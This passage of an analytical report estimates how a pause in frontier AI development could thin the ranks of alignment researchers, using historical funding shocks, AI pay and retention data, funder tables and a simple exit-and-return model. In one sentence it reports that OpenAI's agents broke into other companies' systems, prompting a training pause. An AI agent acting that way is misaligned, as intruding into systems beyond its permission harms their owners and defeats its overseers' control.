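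Work that people can do anywhere is also easy to take abroad. About 9% of Soviet mathematicians emigrated, compared with 5% of Russian researchers in general, according to Shiltsev, and theorists were prominent in the wave of 1992 and 1993. The two percentages are based on different definitions of an emigrant, so the gap may mean little, but if portable work kept people from leaving, one would expect mathematicians to have emigrated at a lower rate than other researchers.

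Many physicists from other institutions who had planned to use the Super Collider stayed together by switching to the Large Hadron Collider. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that closing a facility breaks up its own staff, while outside users can stay together if they have another facility to work with.

### What eight cases cannot show

These cases are all famous, most of them because something went wrong. Historians and auditors have less reason to write about a cancelled programme whose staff all found similar work within a month, so the average loss after a funding shock may be smaller than in these cases. However, most of the accounts also omit people who left early and quietly, which can make the losses look smaller than they were.

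It would be easy to find a pattern here by chance. Suppose that an explanation is worthless but has an even chance of seeming to fit any one case. If only three cases have enough data to test it, it will fit all three one time in eight. With five such explanations, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

The real risk may be higher, because people usually think of explanations like these after hearing about some of the cases.

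Only the studies of grant gaps, Soros grants and stem-cell papers measured losses, or what prevented them, against a comparison group. In the other cases, other events could have caused much of the loss. Apollo's layoffs coincided with a recession, and the Super Collider's physicists were looking for work in an already poor job market. Russia had a political revolution and open borders as well as a funding collapse. According to the National Academies, Russia's scientific workforce had begun to shrink in the late 1980s and fell from nearly 1 million to between 650,000 and 750,000 by 1994.

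The cases also overlap. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that the Super Collider employed a contingent of Russian physicists after the Cold War, so some people may have lost their livelihoods twice. That article and Physics Today both rely on *Science* for the share of the collider's physicists who left the field, so they count as one piece of evidence for that figure.

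Finally, the percentage of people a field lost is a poor guide to which skills it lost. The National Research Council's *Issues Affecting the Future of the U.S. Space Science and Engineering Workforce* (2006) describes lessons from studies for Britain's Ministry of Defence, including advice to track demand for labour down to individual skills and to identify core capabilities in advance. Hardly any of the figures in these cases are that detailed. If only five people in a field of a hundred know how to run a certain process and all five retire, the field loses 5% of its members but may no longer be able to run that process.

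## How AI researchers' job options differ from those of earlier displaced scientists

Many of the displaced engineers and physicists in the earlier cases had to look for work when few employers wanted their skills. AI researchers would enter a pause in a much better position. In late 2026, companies in several countries are competing to hire them, and some researchers own shares worth millions of dollars. But a pause would probably reduce demand for their skills and the value of their shares, and AI is starting to do some of the work that displaced researchers might otherwise take up.

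### Pay and demand

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers up to $100 million to sign with its new laboratory. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay. Less exceptional pay is still high. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) puts average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million and says senior researchers at Google DeepMind commonly earn $500,000 to $2 million a year. In China, researchers below the star level earn 2 million to 3 million yuan (about $280,000 to $420,000), according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

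Two sets of figures show how well the main laboratories keep their staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports results from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*).

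| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (mid-2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | | 64% |

Not all the counts agree. 宁 cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Zeki's figure also includes engineers and may cover different months, so both figures could be right.

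宁 also treats the short time that Anthropic's researchers have been there, a median of 0.8 years, as a sign of high turnover. But the company's research staff had grown by about 150%, and growth that fast would produce almost the same median if nobody ever left. If staff numbers multiply by 2.5 every year, half of the people arrived within the last

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years.

The bigger problem with all these figures is that they come from a period when AI companies were competing with each other, and a pause would stop them all at once. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Those jobs might not be available in a pause, just as engineers leaving Apollo found that aircraft and missile companies were cutting back too. 宁 argues that companies pay so much because an expert can prevent a failed training run, which can waste tens of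 millions of yuan, and because they fear losing that expert to a rival. On this view, much of the extra pay would disappear once the competition ended.

Demand also seems strong outside frontier development, though it is harder to measure. China partly shows where researchers might go in a pause, because fewer companies there still do pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A recruiter quoted in *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen can still afford to do it on a large scale. Over the past year, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies, many of them for specialised start-ups or traditional industries that wanted to adopt AI. Others joined another frontier developer. About 30 of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main model team went to Tencent,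 a move that would be much less likely in a pause that covered both companies.

American companies that build products with AI are also short of people. In November 2026, Serval, a start-up trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, was offering $30,000 signing bonuses and a $10,000 holiday, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). AI researchers could move into robotics too. 钟 describes groups of Chinese engineers moving from self-driving software to robot start-ups, because self-driving cars and robots both have to perceive their surroundings and act on them. Trading firms could also hire AI researchers, as banks hired physicists in the 1980s and 1990s.

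The most famous AI researchers can start their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start one that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. But even well-funded companies can lose researchers. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025 and was losing researchers to OpenAI by January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Investors fund such companies in the hope of better models, so a pause could cut off their funding.

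Because applied AI offers good jobs, displaced researchers would be more likely to leave the field and less likely to be unemployed or have to go abroad. Whether they would return is harder to judge. Most of the younger aerospace engineers in Ware's survey refused to go back, but AI researchers are used to changing employers, and some return to an old one. Lilian Weng, for example, left OpenAI, helped found Thinking Machines, and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI in the summer of 2026 (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Frontier companies could probably afford to rehire many people after a pause, but that would help alignment only if the companies wanted them for alignment work.

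### Skills that need a frontier laboratory

Some AI skills are almost as tied to one kind of facility as the Super Collider staff's were. 华尔街见闻 describes what Chinese researchers call the "recipe" for a model: how large to make it, how to mix the data, what order to train it in and which tricks matter. People learn this by running experiments on thousands of chips at once, and only a few companies own that many. A recruiter quoted in the article estimates that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort. When one of them changes companies, much of the recipe passes to the new employer, sometimes as early as the job interview.

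During a pause, these specialists could keep some of their skills in use by training smaller models, but they would lose practice with the problems that appear only at the largest scale. They could therefore lose expertise in a long pause, as the makers of Fogbank did when their plant closed, although recent training runs are far better documented than the work of a 1980s weapons factory.

Many other skills can be used on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who adapts models to new tasks, tests them for failures or studies their internal workings can do a lot with these models and a modest number of chips. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) mention in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups already build on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi. An alignment researcher who lost a job at a frontier company could use the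 same models at a university or at home.

The main limitation for researchers outside the leading companies is that some alignment questions concern models more capable than any public one, and only the companies have those. This disadvantage might shrink in a pause if the rules stopped the leading companies at a certain level of capability but let others catch up, because outsiders could eventually study models about as good as the best private ones.

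Access to computing power also affects whether researchers want to stay. Axios reports that, besides pay, top researchers care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own approach. Several former and current DeepMind staff told Nolan that morale had fallen, and one said that people who had joined a research laboratory suddenly had to build products for Google. A company might keep paying its staff through a pause and still lose those who came to work on the most advanced models.

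People who specialise in the largest training runs would therefore probably leave the field or move to a country that still allowed such runs. Alignment researchers who can work with open-weight models would be more likely to stay in the field after losing a job. They would also find it easier to return to a frontier company later, because they would still be in practice.

### Where researchers work and what stops them from moving

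The United States employs many of the best AI researchers but trained only some of them. Of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019, 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% in Europe, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. When their think tank repeated the count in 2022, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%.

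Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up 100 of the 2019 group who had taken their first degree in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had gone to China and 3 were in other countries. Most had stayed despite visa delays, travel restrictions and a series of spying prosecutions, many of which collapsed. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

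These 100 people all had good reasons to stay, since American companies and universities wanted them. We therefore can't infer much from the figure of 10 about what they would do if American companies had to stop their most advanced work. The figure may also rise, because Chinese researchers who go home tend to leave after seven to ten years, according to Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*. A doctoral student interviewed for KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around him returned to China. That is one person's impression, but younger people may well be more willing to leave than those already established in 2019. Tencent has already recruited Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

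China also has a growing supply of researchers who never left. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten universities that trained the most NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese. The China AI Atlas finds that 79% of researchers with Chinese doctorates now work in China.

In Europe, much of the competition is between American companies. DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google, made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained most. A European researcher can join an American company without emigrating, but an American pause might also stop work in these companies' European offices. None of these studies gives separate figures for the Gulf states, so it is unclear how many researchers have moved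 there.

Visa rules and non-compete agreements make it harder to change jobs. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs would have to find another employer quickly or leave the country. Non-compete agreements, which are meant to protect a company's secrets, stop people from joining a rival for a certain period. Fortune (2025) reported that some AI companies were using strict ones. California does not enforce most of these agreements, but British courts can. Because the agreements restrict only work for competitors, they could lead a British alignment researcher who could not join another laboratory to leave the field for a job at a hospital or a bank.

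Companies can also sue over secrets. Axios reports that Apple has accused OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Export controls also limit what researchers may take with them. American rules can treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. Published research is generally exempt, so these rules matter most for people who know unpublished training methods.

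The number of researchers who moved abroad would depend mainly on which countries joined the pause. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would want the skills that Americans could no longer use at home, much as NASA wanted the Avro engineers. Those who had studied in China would find the move easiest. If both countries paused, researchers would have few places to go for frontier work. In either case, alignment researchers would have less reason to emigrate, as long as their own work stayed legal and funded.

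### Company shares and how long people could wait

Few earlier scientists had savings like those of some AI researchers. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026), or about $44 million each on average.

The typical employee must have much less. About half of Anthropic's researchers had worked there for less than ten months, and technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments over several years. People who joined early, when the company was worth far less, will own most of the total.

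Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to the German news report *Anthropic* (2026). For someone with an average holding, that 10% was worth about $4.4 million before tax, enough to live on for many years. More shares become available in steps between December and February, and then after each earnings report over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Former employees could also sell on the first day, so people don't have to stay at Anthropic to sell shares they already own. It is too soon to know whether many will leave, a question Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised on the day of the listing.

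Much of this wealth is still in the shares of a single company. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic arranged for investors to buy shares from its staff, but the staff sold fewer than the investors wanted, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*. A pause could therefore reduce people's savings and their job security at the same time. The share price can move quickly even without a pause. It opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.30 on the second, a fall of 21%.

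A pause would also interfere with Anthropic's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it has committed about $800 billion to computing. But it had $131 billion available and could keep selling its existing models, and a pause that covered every company would stop rivals from overtaking it. Its share price would probably fall, but it is hard to say how far. Even after a 75% fall, an average holding would still be worth $11 million.

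Staff at unlisted companies are in a weaker position because they can sell their shares only when the company or an investor arranges it. 宁 points out that a large company sometimes hires a start-up's leaders without buying the start-up, which can leave ordinary employees with worthless stock options. Alignment researchers at universities and charities usually have no shares.

Researchers with savings can more easily stay in the field without pay or wait for a pause to end. Even the Soros grants of $500 helped some Russian scientists continue, and some AI researchers have far more to live on. But people who can afford to work unpaid can also afford to retire, and nobody knows how many would choose each. Wealth has little direct effect on moving abroad beyond making it easier.

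### Automation and the survey of young mathematicians

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. An engineer who lost a job on Apollo could still be useful to a manufacturer once the economy recovered, but a displaced AI researcher might look for programming work that AI increasingly does. A pause wouldn't necessarily stop AI from taking over more of that work, because companies could still find new uses for existing models.

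Axios reports that some AI researchers expect their expertise to earn them high pay for only a limited time, before AI takes over more of the work of developing new models. Researchers who believe this have a reason to take the best-paid job now instead of waiting for a pause to end.

Mathematics is one of the first research fields where this is visible. After AI solved a series of well-known open problems in 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, asked graduate students and postdocs how they had reacted. Between 17 September and 8 October they received 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the respondents, 69.9% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that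 9% of the same respondents thought their chance had risen, 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent-track job, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

The survey shows the direction of the change much more reliably than its size. Someone whose chance of staying had gone from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had almost decided to leave. Brandenberger et al. describe it as an informal check of opinion. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems.

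The comments suggest several ways that AI could drive people out of a field without a funding cut or a ban. One respondent feared that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. Another got started in research by doing a tedious calculation for an older student, and pointed out that AI could easily do it now. If such tasks disappear, beginners will have fewer chances to learn from experienced people. Others didn't enjoy mathematics as much when AI did the difficult parts.

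*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) is less pessimistic, and argues that mathematicians will be needed to interpret, check and explain what AI produces. One survey respondent thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise. Another was considering a move into AI safety, so alignment could gain people from fields that AI disrupts. Alignment may also keep more of its human work than other parts of AI research, since people will presumably want to check for themselves whether AI systems are safe.

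The 70% figure doesn't apply directly to AI researchers, because they still have many employers, while academic mathematicians depend on a small number of permanent posts. But the survey shows that young researchers can lose confidence in a career within months, even when their funding and the rules stay the same.

Automation could make both staying in AI research and leaving it less rewarding, so its effect on departures depends on which loses value faster. If well-paid programming jobs disappear before research jobs do, displaced AI researchers will be more willing to accept modest pay to stay in their field. If AI takes over research first, more of them will leave, and those who want to return after a pause may find AI doing their old jobs. Moving abroad would help little in either case, because employers in other countries can use the same AI.

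## What an AI pause could do to the supply of alignment researchers

Alignment is such a small field that losing a few hundred people would change it greatly. The newest count of the whole field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety, a slightly wider category than alignment research. It found another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, few of whom do alignment research. One reader who worked at a centre with 25 of those 500 commented that its staff covered a broad range of ethics and humanities topics.

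McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Some readers thought he had missed people. One noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards and suggested that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method.

McAleese placed only 90 of the 600 at companies that develop frontier models: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The columnist Olson counted far more in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, she found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because McAleese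 included only teams that work full time on technical safety research.

According to McAleese's figures, frontier companies employ 15% of technical safety researchers. Using Olson's count instead for the companies she covered raises the total to about 890 researchers and the companies' share to 42%.

Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who work outside the frontier companies but need their models. McAleese lists 100 people in total at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. These organisations can test public models on their own, but need a company's cooperation to test a model before its release. If all 100 people count as dependent, between 31% and 54% of the field relies on frontier companies for pay or access to models.

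### Who funds the rest of the field

Most of the other researchers work for charities, universities and small firms, and a few donors supply much of the money. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The table uses estimates from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which also cover policy work.

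| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Not given |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their staff |
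| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | $138 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 54% of the total. Its influence is greater than this share suggests, because Moskovitz also provides almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grants. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, which a pause would restrict. Some of these funders could therefore have less to give just when company researchers needed new jobs.

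### Pauses of weeks, months and years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

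Anthropic has started with its own shorter wait of 14 days (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It covers research meant to expand what AI can do (Radar Digital, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Alignment researchers would keep their salaries and have more time before the next model arrived.

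This most resembles the bird-flu researchers' 60-day halt of 2012, which stretched to a year because it depended on agreement about new rules. A legal wait of fixed length would expire on schedule, so researchers could plan around it. Anthropic's training delay is less predictable because Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

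Employees of the frontier companies made a more open-ended request in their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported on the first signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by early August Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the effort and said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

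Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a similar proposal in June, Fortune (2026) reported. They were worried about AI systems that design and train their own successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes a plan for developers to slow or stop together, and check that the others had done so, if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

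The closest precedent for the employees' letter is the 1974 letter from Paul Berg and his colleagues, because in both, specialists called for limits on their own field. But Berg's group asked biologists to stop certain experiments at once, and a conference reconsidered the halt within months. The AI employees asked for a way to slow AI development without saying when to use it or for how long. They also work for companies that earn their income by selling AI, while the biologists' universities did not depend on selling recombinant DNA.

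Another part of Amodei's plan has no good precedent. Ortutay reports that he wants to block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Virologists could not shorten the 2014 pause by doing better research, but AI companies could resume work sooner by making progress on alignment, which would give them a strong reason to keep funding it.

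Some AI safety advocates, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want governments to stop frontier development for years under an international treaty. If governments paid for alignment research during the halt, the closest precedent would be the American nuclear laboratories after testing ended in 1992. If nobody paid for it, the closest would be the Apollo program, whose engineers lost their jobs when nobody would pay for their work. Neither is a close match, in the first case because the weapons designers already worked for government-funded laboratories and had skills that were of little use elsewhere. Apollo differs because governments would agree to a halt out of fear of AI, so they might well want more alignment research.

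### Why researchers might leave

Lost revenue would matter much more in a long pause than in a short one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay (Parekh, 2026, citing Reuters), so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much harm. OpenAI also paused model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After two or three years without better models, companies might find it harder to raise prices or find funding, and some would cut staff.

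The available models would also get older. Early in a pause, many alignment researchers would be relieved to have time to study a model before its successor replaced it. Years later, the most ambitious might feel that they had learned what they could from it. They might lack the new problems that ageing warheads created for American weapons designers.

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If frontier work did continue in some countries, employers there would still be hiring. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, reports that the United States and China are extending their lead in producing and attracting the best AI researchers. A pause that left out either country would therefore exempt one of the two strongest competitors for staff.

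The argument that researchers would emigrate applies better to people who train frontier models than to alignment researchers, who could probably continue their work legally at home. Few American stem-cell scientists emigrated after the funding limits of 2001, even though those limits directly affected their own work.

### Why they might stay

Many people work on alignment because they think AI could be extremely dangerous, and they would presumably still think so during a pause. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of one of its responsible practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may mention such practices to seem a good cultural fit. What people say in a job interview is weak evidence of what they would give up for their beliefs.

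A resignation is stronger evidence, because the person gives something up. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). His case shows that conviction can outweigh a very well-paid job, but also that it can make people leave.

Researchers can also move into campaigning out of conviction. McAleese records that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, ended its technical research in 2024, and lists it as an advocacy group from that year. If a halt agreed by treaty depended on continued public support, some alignment researchers might decide that defending the treaty was more urgent than their research.

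Demand for alignment researchers is strong. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages staff at frontier companies to start their own projects. It has given $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which had about 10 technical staff in McAleese's count. Both organisations could hire people who lost their jobs at AI companies.

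Less experienced people may find it harder to get funding. Manifund's bulletin describes one funding round in 2026 that supported 33 of 581 applications, and another that funded eight of more than 100 applicants. Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, but a surplus of money at the top of the field doesn't guarantee a beginner a salary. Junior university researchers were also the most exposed in the past cases.

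There is much stronger reason to expect alignment researchers to stay in the field through a pause of a few months than through one of several years. In a longer pause, whether they stay depends mainly on who pays them. Researchers might accept lower pay because of their beliefs about AI risk, but most would still need some income.

### How many might be left

A simple formula gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that a field has *N* researchers, that a share *q* of those remaining leaves each year, and that the pause lasts *T* years. When it ends, a share *r* of the leavers comes back. The number of researchers is then

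*N* × [(1 − *q*)ᵀ + *r* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ)].

For 1,000 people, a 30% exit rate, a two-year pause and a quarter of leavers returning, this gives

1,000 × [0.49 + 0.25 × 0.51] ≈ 618.

The past cases support a wide range of exit rates. About a third of the scientists whom Kwiek and Szymula followed had stopped publishing within five years, or roughly 8% a year, without any special shock. Staff numbers at Russian research organisations fell at about the same yearly rate in the 1990s, but that figure is net of new recruits, so the share who left must have been higher. Only about 40% of the physicists who lost jobs at the Super Collider were working in their field 14 months later, which is a loss of more than 50% a year.

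There is less evidence on how many people return. Hardly any Russian emigrants had come back after a decade, but of the 138 aerospace engineers in Ware's survey who received a real offer from the industry, 63 accepted it. That rate, about 45%, is probably near the upper limit for the share who return, because many people who leave never get such an offer. The table shows how many of the original 1,000 would be working in the field after two years.

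| Yearly exit rate | Nobody returns | 25% return | 45% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 846 | 885 | 916 |
| 30% | 490 | 618 | 720 |
| 50% | 250 | 438 | 588 |

An annual departure rate of 30% looks rather pessimistic for alignment. If company researchers left at 50% a year, as if every company had closed its alignment team, and everyone else left at the normal 8%, the combined rate in the first year would be about 14% if companies employed 15% of the field, and about 26% if they employed 42%. The rate would probably not go much higher unless donations also fell.

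The length of the pause matters at least as much. If a quarter of leavers return, a 90-day pause would leave about 936 of the 1,000 at a 30% exit rate and 985 at 8%. A pause of seven and a half years, as long as the stem-cell limits lasted, would leave about 302 at the higher rate and 651 at the lower. The figures for long pauses are especially uncertain because the formula assumes that people leave at a constant rate. In the grant-gap study, most of the damage seems to have happened early, so the exit rate might fall once the people with the best alternatives had gone. The chance of returning would probably fall too, as leavers settled into other careers.

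New entrants could make up for much of the loss. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers has grown by 21% a year. If 8% leave in a normal year, about 290 people must join a field of 1,000 each year to produce that growth. The next table assumes that new entrants join at the end of each year, then leave and return at the same rates as everyone else (30% and 25%).

| New entrants during a two-year pause | Researchers afterwards |
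|---|---|
| None | 618 |
| 218 a year, a quarter fewer than normal | 1,004 |
| 290 a year, as before | 1,132 |
| No pause, with growth of 21% a year | 1,464 |

If a quarter fewer people entered the field, a drop about as large as the one in American engineering enrolment after Apollo, the field would end up no bigger than it was at the start. Even with normal recruitment, it would be more than 300 people smaller than without a pause, and about 45% of its 1,132 researchers would have joined within the past year or so. Alignment already has plenty of keen beginners and too few experienced people to supervise them, so the loss would be worse than it looks from headcount alone.

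A pause could also bring in people who had been building frontier models. Olson's figures imply that the four companies have about 10,600 employees who do not work on safety. If 2% of them switched to alignment each year, the field would gain about 210 people, almost enough to keep it at 1,000 without any other recruits. Many of these employees are not researchers, and those who are would need time to learn a new specialty, but they would bring recent experience training large models.

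Preventing departures and encouraging returns have similar effects in this range. In the example that ends with 618 people, cutting the exit rate from 30% to 20% raises the result to 730, and increasing the share who return from 25% to 45% raises it to 720. Keeping people is probably the better aim, because those who leave and return don't work on alignment for part of the pause.

### Which retention measures would work for alignment

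Small emergency grants would be easy to copy. Speed matters more than size, because delays of little more than 30 days were enough to lose staff in the American grant gaps. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, already takes an average of only five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000 and 12 days for career grants of up to $200,000, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. That budget would support about 125 researchers for a year at $160,000 each, the yearly pay that Schmidt Sciences offers its AI fellows.

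These schemes might not cope with hundreds of applications in the same month. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes donors who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have very few advisers to find and check projects. Soros's foundation avoided this problem in 1993 by using simple eligibility rules instead of expert review. Its requirement of three published papers would not suit alignment, because companies keep some of the work private. A funder could instead agree with the companies in advance on a list of eligible teams.

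Like Soros's grants, these would mainly help people with few other offers, and would do less for senior company researchers.

A second funder helps only if it doesn't lose money for the same reason as the first. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had at least five principal supporters in 2025, when it raised more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. But one of them, the AI Safety Fund, comes from a group of AI companies and now seems to be winding down, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has since taken on Moskovitz as a donor. An organisation preparing for a pause should find out where its funders' wealth comes from. Governments, and donors with no stake in AI companies, would be the most useful funders to add.

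Keeping a core of experienced staff would be affordable. If frontier companies employ about 378 safety researchers, as Olson's and McAleese's counts together imply, paying them all $160,000 would cost about $60 million a year, excluding computing and other costs. That is 6% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Many of the researchers would have to accept a large pay cut. If money ran short, researchers who can supervise others should come first, since the few who stayed at Edinburgh made it possible to train new people quickly once funding returned.

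Continued practice is harder to support with grants, because it requires models and chips. Manifund reports that Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for safety and security research in Britain, which would help researchers there work on open-weight models. Only AI companies can provide their most advanced models. Amodei's proposed law would place outside evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, and a pause agreement could do the same for displaced alignment researchers. The agreement could also allow small training runs for testing safety methods, as the United States allowed underground nuclear experiments that stopped short of an explosion. Governments would have to write such exceptions carefully, since a company could describe almost any training run as safety research.
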